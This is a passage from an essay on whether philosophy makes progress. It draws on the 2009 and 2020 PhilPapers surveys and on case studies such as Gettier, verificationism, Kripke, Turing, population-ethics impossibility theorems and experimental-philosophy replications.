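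| Scientific realism or anti-realism? | Realism 72.4 | Anti-realism 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Theism or atheism? | Atheism 66.9 | Theism 18.9 | 14.0 |
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism 62.1 | Anti-realism 26.1 | 11.8 |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2 | Libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 51.9 | No 32.1 | 15.9 |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No (nominalism) 41.9 | Yes (Platonism) 38.4 | 19.7 |
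| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0 | One box 31.2 | 30.2 |
| Theories of right action | Virtue ethics 37.0 | Deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 | 18.2 |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor that is almost always right has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The puzzle is which choice is rational. Part of the division comes from unfamiliarity with the problem. About 40% of the respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know it well enough to answer, and the table leaves them out.

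Philosophers agree more about some practical moral questions than about moral theory. Among those who answered the additional questions, 81.7% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible. So philosophers with rival theories often reach the same verdict, which helps anyone who needs a verdict but not a theory. But shared politics might explain this agreement as well as shared reasoning does, since 53.0% of respondents favoured socialism and 29.5% capitalism. Philosophers agreed less about eating animals, with 48.0% thinking it permissible to eat meat, 26.5% choosing vegetarianism and 18.4% veganism.

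The organisers also asked how much progress philosophy has made. Only 3.8% said none, 46.6% said a little and 41.7% a lot. Dietrich's view is therefore very unpopular among philosophers, though he would expect them to reject it. On the aim of philosophy, 55.8% named understanding and 42.2% truth or knowledge, and many named more than one aim. This gives some support to Keren's account of what philosophers aim for, but there is hardly a consensus.

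### The chance that two philosophers agree

Percentages like these are easier to compare when they become a single number. Suppose that shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of a large group hold three rival views. If you pick two members at random, the chance that both hold the first view is p₁², and so on, so the chance that they agree is:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

The best 2020 figures to use are those that count only people who endorsed a single answer, which are available for the 648 respondents from departments like those in the 2009 survey. On the external world, 83.2% were non-sceptical realists, 4.3% were sceptics, 4.0% were idealists, and 8.5% gave some other answer. Leaving out the "other" group and rescaling gives 90.9%, 4.7% and 4.4%. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents from the remaining group agree is therefore 0.909² + 0.047² + 0.044², or about 0.83.

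For theories of right action, the rescaled shares are 36.3% for deontology, 34.4% for consequentialism and 29.4% for virtue ethics. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree is 0.363² + 0.344² + 0.294², or about 0.34. If each picked one of the three theories at random, the chance would be about 0.33.

If each "other" answer counts as a disagreement with everybody, the chance of agreement falls from 83% to 70% for the external world and from 34% to 13% for right action. This overstates the disagreement, because many of the people who answered "other" were undecided or thought that two of the theories were both partly right. Still, the results depend heavily on how this group is counted, and the headline figures give little information about it.

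The same numbers can be used to calculate a version of Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Chalmers suggested. If the baseline is random choice among the three options, the score is 0.75 out of 1 for the external world and almost exactly 0 for right action. For free will, it rose from 0.30 in 2009 to 0.36 in 2020, as the probability of agreement rose from 53% to 57%.

### What changed between 2009 and 2020

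The full results of the two surveys are not comparable, because the 2020 survey went to many more kinds of department and used a different form. PhilPapers therefore offers three narrower comparisons. The first compares the 99 departments of 2009 with 100 departments that the organisers selected in a similar way in 2020. The second compares the same departments in both years, and the third compares the same people, those in the 2009 target group who answered both surveys.

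PhilPapers measures change by "swing", the change in a view's strength. A view's strength is its share minus the average share of all the views on offer. Swing is useful because more people gave "other" answers to many questions in 2020, which lowered the shares of rival views together. For example, classical logic, the standard system in which every statement is either true or false, fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. Non-classical logic had one of the largest swings, at 6.7 points, even though its share rose only from 15.4% to 17.0% and most of those who left classical logic did not move to it.

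Across comparable departments, support for invariantism changed the most, falling 7.5 points. Invariantism is the view that the standard for knowing something does not vary with the context in which people say that someone knows it. Its main rival, contextualism, gained 5.1 points. Belief in knowledge independent of experience gained 4.3, compatibilism 3.5, moral realism 2.7, atheism 1.8 and physicalism 1.1.

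Most of these shifts are too small to mean much. With samples of 931 and 648, sampling error alone could easily produce a swing of about four points even if both samples had been random, which they were not. The changes in logic and in views about knowledge are probably real, and the gains for compatibilism and moral realism may be real too.

The average chance that two philosophers agreed on a question was 55.5% in 2009 and 56.2% in 2020, leaving out "other" answers. Picking answers at random would give about 45%. These averages cover the 29 of 30 shared questions for which the published comparison has figures. Agreement rose on 15 of them and fell on 14, in several cases only slightly.

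Most swings among the same people were under two points. A swing is a net figure, so if fifty compatibilists became libertarians and fifty libertarians became compatibilists, it would be zero. The small swings fit the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but they don't show that conversions are as rare as Smith believes. Counting individual changes of answer would be a better test.

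Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the largest change was on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The share who would turn it fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. A change in the questionnaire is a likelier cause than a growing reluctance to sacrifice one person for five. In 2020 the organisers added the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among respondents who would not push him, 83.6% would turn the trolley if they saw the trolley question first, but only 67.1% if they had already answered the footbridge question. Among everyone who chose one of the two main answers, about 89% of those who saw the trolley question first would turn it, almost the same as the 90% in 2009. Professional training evidently doesn't prevent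 such order effects, although the organisers found hardly any others among thousands of pairs of questions.

Some of the change came from new people joining the profession. Belief in knowledge independent of experience became more common in comparable departments, but slightly less common among philosophers who answered both surveys. Younger philosophers were more likely to be vegans, and this answer had the strongest link with age. If they keep that view, the profession will move towards it as older philosophers retire, even if nobody changes their mind.

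The comparison shows that views in these departments did not converge rapidly between 2009 and 2020, but it can't rule out slow convergence. Compatibilism gained 3.7 percentage points over those eleven years, and at that rate it would reach 90% at about the end of the century. But two surveys give no good reason to expect that rate to continue, and Lovejoy's cycles of fashion would look the same as slow convergence over so short a period. A third survey would help, but PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent.

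The figures also don't show whether a shift was an improvement. Bourget and Chalmers deliberately do not claim that popular views are more likely to be true.

### Do specialists agree more?

If philosophers made progress by working on a question, one might expect those who work on it most to agree more than their colleagues, and sometimes they do. The next table gives 2020 results, excluding "other" answers.

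| View | Specialists | Specialists holding it (%) | Other philosophers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | Philosophy of religion | 77.8 | 17.0 |
| Beauty and other aesthetic value are objective | Aesthetics | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | Decision theory | 22.7 | 46.1 |
| Abstract objects exist | Metaphysics | 64.2 | 43.2 |
| The mind is physical | Philosophy of mind | 66.6 | 60.8 |
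| Scientific realism | Philosophy of science | 76.5 | 84.3 |
| Classical logic | Logic | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Contextualism about knowledge | Epistemology | 49.8 | 71.3 |

On questions in their own fields, decision theorists, aestheticians and metaphysicians are more united than other philosophers. Logicians and epistemologists are more divided, perhaps because they know the problems with the view that outsiders take for granted. So expertise does not reliably bring agreement, but it does change opinion. In 2009, support for a view differed by an average of 9.3 percentage points between specialists and other philosophers. Between 2009 and 2020, philosophers as a whole moved closer to the specialists on logic, but on knowledge they moved towards a view that epistemologists favour much less than other philosophers do.

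Newcomb's problem is the most encouraging case for optimists about philosophical progress. It looks like one of the most divided questions in philosophy, but about three-quarters of decision theorists take both boxes. Only 31 respondents in 2009 listed decision theory as a specialism, though, and they may have learned the answer from one another.

Philosophy of religion has by far the largest gap, and hardly anyone takes it as evidence that God exists. The obvious explanation is that religious people are more likely to specialise in the subject, but the surveys can't confirm this because they record people's views only after they have specialised. The direction of influence could well differ between fields. Someone may go into philosophy of religion because of a faith they grew up with, but people are unlikely to go into decision theory because of an early conviction about Newcomb's problem.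 Researchers could separate the two directions of influence by asking graduate students for their views before they choose a field, and again ten years later.

### How badly philosophers guessed

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a Metasurvey asking philosophers to predict the results. It had 216 participants from the target group. With "other" answers excluded, the typical guess was wrong by 14.8 percentage points. For a question with two answers, that is roughly like predicting an even split when the actual split is 65 to 35.

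Participants underestimated the leading view's majority on 19 questions and named the wrong leading view on four others. On average, they expected an even split on the analytic–synthetic distinction, but 70.6% of those who took a side accepted it. Quine's attack on the distinction seems to have changed what philosophers believed about their colleagues more than what they believed about the distinction. Participants expected 67.0% to be scientific realists, but 86.6% were, and they expected 52.9% to be moral realists, but 67.0% were.

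This is the best evidence for Frances's suggestion that philosophers agree about more than they notice. Part of it has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people who don't know an answer tend to guess near the middle. This alone would make them underestimate large majorities. But it can't explain every error, since participants expected 67.7% to hold that aesthetic value is subjective, when only 45.7% did. They also weren't simply assuming that everyone agreed with them, because on average they slightly underestimated how popular their own views were.

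Such mistakes affect how philosophers work. Bourget and Chalmers point out that a community's received wisdom probably depends less on what most members believe than on what they think the others believe. An author who wrongly thinks her colleagues reject a premise may leave out a good argument that relies on it, or spend ten pages defending it when nearly all her readers already accept it.

### What the questions and the sample leave out

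The organisers looked for well-known questions that would fit a multiple-choice format, and did not ask, for example, whether slavery is wrong. Frances's point about famous controversies therefore applies, and the results do not measure how much philosophers agree about philosophy as a whole. They are a better guide to how much philosophers agree on the big questions, although no one asked physicists or biologists comparable questions.

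Short labels can also mislead. Despite Gettier's counterexamples, 23.6% of those who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Either the standard example of a philosophical result is much less secure than people think, or some respondents understood "justified" in a stronger sense that Gettier's cases don't refute, and the survey doesn't show which. Specialists seem to have the most trouble with the labels. In 2009, 38.8% of epistemologists refused to choose between empiricism and rationalism. Bourget and Chalmers defend the labels by arguing that longer descriptions would have introduced new ambiguities, and that people would have reported the results by label anyway. They later conceded, in *Editors' thoughts*, that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

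An essay in The Point makes the more radical complaint that much of the best philosophy challenges a question instead of answering it. It invites readers to imagine Wittgenstein or Heidegger filling in the form. On this view, adding questions from other traditions would not help, because the format assumes that philosophers choose between set answers. The complaint fairly describes what the surveys miss, but it has less force against using them to measure convergence, since both sides in that dispute are asking whether philosophers agree on answers. Respondents who reject a question can also choose "The question is too unclear to answer", which no more than 9.8% did on any question in 2009.

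About 80% of respondents to the 2020 survey described themselves as analytic philosophers, 56% worked in the United States, and none of the questions came from a non-Western tradition. In the 2009 survey, those who identified with the analytic tradition were noticeably more likely than others to be realists about the external world and about science. The surveys therefore probably overstate how far the world's philosophers agree on these questions.

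Low response rates also make the results less certain. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to reply. When the organisers reweighted the 2020 results for gender and specialism, most shares moved by less than three percentage points, but the share who thought that contradictions can never be true fell from 54.2% to 44.8%, and the share who saw a lot of philosophical progress fell from 41.5% to 38.3%. The organisers could not correct for differences they had no data on. For example, philosophers who think the field makes no progress may have been less likely to reply.

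## Questions that philosophy has settled or handed to the sciences

Surveys record what philosophers believe, but learning what persuaded them requires following particular questions over time. The usual starting point is Edmund Gettier's argument against the definition of knowledge. Nearly a quarter of survey respondents in 2020 seemed not to accept his argument.

### Gettier and the definition of knowledge

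Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against the view that people know something whenever it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in a belief, they are also justified in believing what they correctly deduce from it. He then described a man, Smith, who has applied for a job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

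Philosophers quickly agreed that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief fails. Dutant (2015) points out in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* that Gilbert Ryle's 1960 encyclopedia entry still presented a quite different view of knowledge as the traditional one. By 1967 another encyclopedia described justified true belief as both the traditional definition and a refuted one. Almost all epistemologists now accept the refutation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*.

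Four years is very fast for philosophy, and it helped that the definition was fairly new. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, looked at nine epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that their authors rarely tried to define knowledge. Many thought that knowing was not a kind of believing at all. Definitions like the one Gettier attacked became popular only after the Second World War, when A. J. Ayer, Norman Malcolm and others proposed them, and Ryle still called them a vogue in 1952. So the view Gettier overturned had been popular for about fifteen years, although philosophers soon came to attribute it to Plato.

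Dutant suggests that nearly all Western philosophers before 1950 held a stricter view. They thought a person knows something only if their belief has a mark that only true beliefs have and that anyone paying enough attention can recognise. Smith's belief has no such mark, so his story is no objection to this view. Philosophers gave it up in the 1950s largely because it implied that people know almost nothing, and hardly any analytic epistemologists went back to it. If Dutant is right, this was a bigger change of mind than the one Gettier caused. But no new argument seems to have caused it. Sceptics had been concluding for centuries that people know almost nothing, and philosophers became unwilling to accept that conclusion.

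Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In a 2020 survey, 32.2% of those who answered the question favoured some other analysis of knowledge, and 30.6% thought that no analysis exists. In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri argues that Gettier's cases do not obviously refute the old definition, though he thinks they point to a flaw in it.

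### The verification principle

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. Under their verification principle, a statement is meaningful only if its meaning alone makes it true or false, as in logic and mathematics, or if observation could in principle count for or against it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann first stated the principle explicitly in 1930. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) made it famous in English.

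Early critics objected that the verification principle was too strict, that it undermined itself because no observation could verify it, and that nobody can work out how to verify a statement without already understanding it. Positivists could answer the charge that it undermined itself by offering the principle as a proposal about how to use language, as Rudolf Carnap did. They had more trouble stating the principle precisely. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) go through the attempts in order. If observations must be able to prove a meaningful statement conclusively, laws of nature are meaningless, because nobody can observe every case. If observations must be able to refute it conclusively, "there is a unicorn somewhere" is meaningless, because nobody can look everywhere. "For every substance there is a solvent" fails both tests.

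Ayer therefore proposed a weaker criterion, under which a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. But nonsense such as "the Absolute is lazy" meets this criterion. Together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white", it implies that the page is white, which the premise does not imply alone.

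In 1946 Ayer restricted the premises. A statement is directly verifiable if, combined with observation statements, it implies a further observation statement that they don't imply alone. It is indirectly verifiable if, combined with directly verifiable premises, it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church took any three observation statements O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which implies another, and any statement S at all, and wrote down:

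(not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)

Combined with O₁, this implies O₃, so it is directly verifiable. Combined with S, it implies O₂, so S is indirectly verifiable, however nonsensical S may be. (If the formula happens to imply O₂ without any help from S, then not-S passes the test instead.)

By the 1960s, some thirty years after Waismann stated the principle, most philosophers had given it up. A writer in The New York Review of Books finds "a whiff of the ridiculous" about logical positivism today. Church refuted only one definition, though, and the belief that no definition will work rests on repeated failures to find one. Verhaegh notes that historians also think the Vienna philosophers' views were subtler than their critics claimed. Even so, this is one of the better examples of philosophers changing their minds because of an argument. Carl Hempel, who belonged to the movement, raised some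 of the most damaging objections, and Ayer came to accept that his own definitions had failed.

### A refutation that came undone, and one that lasted

The positivists also treated three distinctions as one, which Gutting separates in *What Philosophers Know*. The first is between what people know from experience and what they know by thought alone. The second, which Quine attacked, is the analytic–synthetic distinction between truths of meaning and other truths. The third is between what must be so and what could have been otherwise. The positivists held that whatever people know by thought alone is true by meaning and therefore necessary, and that whatever they learn from experience could have been otherwise.

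In December 1950 Quine read "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" to the American Philosophical Association. He rejected the distinction between statements that are true by meaning and statements that are true because of facts about the world. Every attempt to explain "true by meaning", he argued, relies on a related idea, such as synonymy, that needs explaining just as much. He also argued that experience tests people's beliefs together, not one by one, so they could in principle give up any belief, even a law of logic, if they changed enough of the others. Many philosophers concluded that he had refuted the distinction. In 1956 H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied that people largely agree on how to apply it to sentences that are new to them, so there must be some distinction, even if nobody can define it without using related terms.

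Most philosophers accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction in both the 2009 and the 2020 survey. A list of settled questions drawn up in 1975 might well have included Quine's rejection of it. Quine may never have convinced a majority, since nobody counted at the time and philosophers in 2009 greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with him. In that case, the list would already have been wrong in 1975. In Gutting's view, Quine helped philosophers understand the distinction but did not refute it.

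Saul Kripke's attack on the positivists' scheme has lasted better. In lectures at Princeton in January 1970, he argued that people learn some necessary truths from experience. The Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and astronomers discovered that both are the planet Venus. Kripke held that a name is a "rigid designator", meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "The brightest object in the evening sky" is not rigid, because something other than Venus could have been the brightest. But "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both rigidly refer to Venus, and there is no possible situation in which Venus is not Venus. So it is a necessary truth that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although nobody could have discovered it just by thinking.

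Nobody has measured how quickly philosophers came to accept this, but Kripke's argument, like Frankfurt's, was among the candidates in Chalmers's informal poll. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of names to go with it. In 2020, 38.7% of those surveyed held that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence means, a view close to Kripke's, and 36.1% favoured its main rival. Gutting finds no decisive argument in Kripke's text, or in Quine's or Gettier's. He adds that philosophers who reject Kripke's general theory can still use rigid designation to distinguish names from descriptions.

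### Questions that left philosophy

Newton called his 1687 book on motion and gravity *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. People gradually stopped regarding questions about motion as philosophy once they could settle them by calculation and measurement. But Newton's followers argued with Leibniz about whether space is a thing in its own right or only a set of relations between bodies, and that question is still open. In 2020, 45.4% of philosophers who answered a question about spacetime chose the relational view and 27.5% chose the opposing view.

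Psychology became a separate science in the late nineteenth century, a change usually marked by Wilhelm Wundt's founding of a laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. One question that moved from philosophy to psychology was whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he suddenly gained it. William Molyneux put this question to John Locke in a letter in 1688. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five young people in India shortly after surgery had given them sight. They did barely better than chance at picking out by eye an object they had just felt, though those tested again later had improved greatly. Philosophers now use such data to debate Molyneux's question, but they still disagree about whether these results answer it.

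Linguists took over much of the study of meaning after about 1970, when the philosopher Richard Montague showed how to treat parts of English as a formal language. They can now explain in detail how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. There is still no agreement about what gives words their meaning in the first place.

The clearest success concerns computability. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether it is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to say what a procedure is. Alan Turing did so in 1936 by analysing how a clerk calculates with pencil and paper. The clerk can tell apart only a limited number of symbols, sees a few at a time and has a limited number of states of mind. What he sees and his state of mind determine what he writes,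 where he looks next and which state he enters. A simple machine can do all of this. Turing then proved that no such machine can work out, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. The procedure Hilbert and Ackermann asked for would have made this possible, so it cannot exist.

Church had reached the same answer a little earlier from a definition that looked nothing like Turing's, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. Logicians accepted Turing's definition within a few years. Nobody can prove that it captures the ordinary idea of a procedure, because that idea is informal. Definitions of knowledge have the same limitation, but no counterexample to Turing's definition has persuaded logicians as Gettier's persuaded epistemologists. In 1950 Turing discussed whether a machine could think, which remained a philosophical question.

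### Who gets the credit

Optimists and sceptics can agree on these histories and still disagree about whether they count as philosophical progress. Optimists argue that if a question stops being philosophical once somebody has a way to answer it, philosophy will seem to make no progress, however many questions philosophers help to answer. Sceptics reply that people went to philosophers to ask about God, freedom and how to live, and that those questions remain unsettled.

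In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers doubts that philosophy in today's sense deserves credit for physics, because "philosophy" used to cover a much wider field. He also argues that crediting it with psychology, logic, linguistics and economics would not bring its progress close to that of the hard sciences, because those fields answered only a small fraction of the questions that philosophers considered big in 1809 or 1909.

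A fairer count would take all the questions that philosophers were asking at some date and follow each one, whoever answered it. Nobody has such a list, so nobody can say what proportion of philosophical questions has ever received an agreed answer. The cases described here are ones that philosophers remember, and Chalmers collected his candidates by asking specifically for successes. A dozen successes would be impressive out of fifty questions but negligible out of five thousand. Hilbert's and Russell's lists are two possible denominators, but each was one man's selection. Historians could instead take every question that contributors to a journal such as *Mind* tried to answer in 1900, and trace what became of it. They would have to decide when a question had turned into a different one, the same difficulty that Stoljar's successor problems raise.

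### Negative and conditional results

Van Inwagen remarked that if philosophers agree on any thesis, it is a negative one, and the answers to Chalmers's informal poll largely support this. Chalmers lists fifteen candidates besides Gettier's argument and a theorem about probability. Most are arguments against fairly specific views, such as H. L. A. Hart's against the theory that laws are a sovereign's commands. Chalmers sees at most four as somewhat positive: Descartes's argument that he exists, Hilary Putnam's that what words mean depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, and perhaps Kripke's argument and the argument from evil to atheism. Surveys show that philosophers are far from unanimous about the conclusions of Putnam's argument and the argument from evil.

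Negative results are easier to reach than positive ones because one good counterexample can defeat a general theory, but passing many tests doesn't prove one. Philosophers also agree on many conditional claims. For example, physicalists and their opponents can both accept that if zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

Gutting concedes that philosophers as a profession have not answered the big questions, but he thinks they know a good deal, much of it about distinctions and their limits. He thinks decades of work on Gettier's problem have confirmed that justified true belief is a sound account of knowledge in a wide range of cases and shown where it fails. He also thinks philosophers can learn that a broad picture of the world, such as materialism or theism, is worth developing, even if they can't show that it is true. This seems a less valuable kind of knowledge, because logical positivism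 also looked well worth developing in 1936.

Gutting looks for answers to the big questions in the convictions that people bring to philosophy, such as a religious faith or a belief in liberal democracy. He thinks people may reasonably keep the convictions that survive philosophical scrutiny. His model is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he reads as a defence of convictions about a just society that Rawls and his readers already held. This approach gives some help to a person who must act, but it doesn't help resolve a disagreement between two people whose opposed convictions have both survived scrutiny.

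A negative result is more helpful for deciding what to do when it removes more of the options. Refuting one of two options settles the matter. Refuting one of ten equally likely options raises the probability of each of the others only from 10% to about 11%, and in philosophy a refined version of the refuted view often takes its place. Turing's result is useful because it rules out every attempt to write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The case of the surgeon and the five patients is less useful to a health minister. It may convince her that saving the most lives cannot be the only rule, but she won't learn from it what the other rules are.

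Conditional results help people who already accept the condition. Suppose a minister is sure that any animal able to suffer deserves legal protection. She can ask whether lobsters suffer without settling the rest of moral theory. If they do, a colleague who is unsure of her principle learns only that lobsters deserve protection if the principle is true.

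## New methods in philosophy and what they changed

Turing could prove his result about computation because logicians had spent the previous half-century building a language precise enough to state it. Philosophers have since adopted other new methods, usually hoping to settle questions that ordinary argument had left open. If poor methods are the reason philosophy is slow, philosophers should have answered questions faster after adopting each new one, at least the questions it was meant for.

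### Logic from Frege to Tarski

The logic that philosophers inherited from Aristotle handles "all men are mortal" well but handles sentences that combine "every" and "some" badly. It can't explain why "every number is smaller than some number" is true while "some number is larger than every number" is false. Gottlob Frege needed such sentences because he wanted to derive arithmetic from logic without gaps in the proofs. In 1879 he published a notation built on quantifiers, phrases such as "for every x" and "there is an x", whose order shows the difference. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and then defined an argument as valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A critic can therefore show that an argument is invalid by finding one reinterpretation that does.

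The new logic largely settled a dispute about things that don't exist. "The golden mountain does not exist" seems true, but a true sentence apparently has to be about something. Alexius Meinong concluded that there are objects, such as the golden mountain, that don't exist. In 1905 Russell used quantifiers to rewrite the sentence as "it is not the case that there is exactly one thing that is both golden and a mountain", which doesn't refer to any such object. Strawson complained that Russell had misdescribed ordinary English, and a few philosophers still defend Meinong. But most no longer think the grammar of such sentences is a reason to believe in the objects.

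Frege also cared about whether numbers exist, but his logic did little to settle that question. He thought numbers were objects whose existence logic alone could establish. In 1902 Russell wrote to him that his axioms implied a contradiction, since they allowed a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Later mathematicians avoided the contradiction with new axioms about sets, but few people regard those axioms as pure logic. More than a century later, philosophers were still almost evenly divided about whether abstract objects exist.

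Logicians answered questions about what follows from what much faster than before. They answered Hilbert and Ackermann's question in eight years. But the new logic also gave philosophers a new disagreement, over which logic is correct, and the surveys suggest they have become less settled on this since 2009.

### An impossibility theorem with small numbers

A contradiction in a moral theory can go unnoticed for a long time when the theory is stated in ordinary prose. Economists and philosophers try to find such contradictions by writing moral principles as axioms and proving what they jointly imply. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this approach famous in 1951, when he proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In philosophy, the approach's best-known results concern population ethics,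 the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

In 1984 Derek Parfit described what he called the repugnant conclusion. It holds that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people want to reject this, but it follows from assumptions they tend to accept. Suppose numbers measure how well a life goes, and a life is worth living if its number is above zero.

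| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101 and 990 people at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because the first ten people are slightly better off and the other 990 have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and no inequality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which means a thousand lives barely worth living are better than ten excellent ones. The same argument works for a larger starting population if the other numbers are increased too. Yew-Kwang Ng published a theorem along these lines in 1989.

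One way out is to judge populations by their average welfare, which makes A+ far worse than A. But suppose we must add to A either one person in misery, at −50, or a hundred people with good lives, at 50. The first would lower the average to about 86 and the second to about 55, so the average view favours adding the miserable person.

The step from A to A+ resembles the Mere Addition Principle, roughly that adding people with worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse. As Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out, this principle is controversial, and Parfit's paradox and most later versions depended on it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, managed without it. He considered theories that rank populations by welfare alone, and proved that any such theory that satisfies three reasonable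 conditions has at least one of three unwelcome consequences:

- The repugnant conclusion.
- The sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are. The average view implies this.
- The anti-egalitarian conclusion, that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average.

The populations in the table illustrate the first part of the reasoning. Someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion will deny that Z is better than A. If they also reject the anti-egalitarian conclusion, they can't rank A+ above Z, so they can't rank A+ above A either. Yet ten people at 101 are surely better than ten people at 100, since one of the three conditions is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. So adding the 990 worthwhile lives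 must have made things worse. The other two conditions then lead to the sadistic conclusion. The first is that if adding some people who are worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad. The second is, roughly, that giving enough people excellent lives can make up for one life slightly below zero.

Arrhenius went further in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) by replacing the requirement that a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker condition, which roughly forbids preferring the huge population when it also contains people in agony. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas later gave much shorter proofs and corrected an apparent problem in Arrhenius's favourite theorem, more cleanly than philosophers usually find and repair mistakes in arguments about ethics.

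Henry Sidgwick asked in 1874 whether total or average happiness matters, so the sixteen years from Parfit's paradox to Arrhenius's general theorem of 2000 were fast by the standards of the subject. But Arrhenius answered only whether a theory with all the features people wanted could exist. He proved that no theory can meet three particular conditions and also avoid three particular conclusions. Accepting or rejecting each of these six claims gives 64 combinations, and the theorem rules out only the one most people would have chosen. That result matters a great deal, but the proof gives no reason to give up one claim rather than another.

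Philosophers have responded by giving up different claims. In 2021, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, including Ng, declared that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate. Others question whether any two populations can always be compared. The philosopher Knutsson holds that population ethics does have a satisfactory theory, and rejects the assumption that some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, the repugnant conclusion has led to many new lines of research, which is welcome but doesn't amount to an answer.

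### Testing what people would say

Philosophers often support a premise by reporting what "we" would say about an imaginary case. Experimental philosophers test such reports, usually by giving short stories to people with no training in philosophy. In the most famous study, which Knobe published in 2003, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment and not caring either way. 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. People's moral judgment seems to influence their judgment about intention here, whereas philosophers had usually supposed that people first work out what someone intended and then decide whether to blame him.

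During the 2010s psychologists found that many of their published results did not replicate, so experimental philosophers had reason to worry about theirs. In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. For nearly every year, they chose the most cited paper and two others at random. Twenty research teams in eight countries ran the replications, typically with about twice as many participants as the originals. The teams judged 31 of the 40 replications (77.5%) successful. On a stricter test, which a study failed if its original effect was larger than the new data allowed, 24 of 34 (70.6%) passed. In a similar project in psychology, between 36% and 47% of studies replicated, depending on the measure.

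Studies that changed the content of a story, as Knobe's did, replicated 90.3% of the time. One of the four studies that changed only the circumstances in which people read a story replicated, as did one of the four that compared groups of people. A critic on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* objected that so few studies of group differences can't support a general conclusion.

A finding can also replicate and still give little support to the theory based on it. In one study that Cova and colleagues discuss, 23% of participants said that people in a deterministic world are morally responsible when the act was one that arouses little emotion, compared with 64% when it was one that arouses a lot. This suggested that emotion might explain why people favor compatibilism in some cases and not in others. A later analysis of several replications found that the effect was real but accounted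 for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

The liveliest argument has been about whether philosophical intuitions vary by culture. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most East Asian participants attributed knowledge in a Gettier case, whereas most Western participants did not. If that were right, the force of Gettier's well-known argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief might depend on where its readers grew up. Later researchers did not find the difference. The largest test, the *Registered Replication Report* of 2024, covered 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in matched Gettier-type cases. The size of the effect depended on the story. About 70% of the participants were white, so the study is weaker evidence about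 all cultures than the number of regions suggests.

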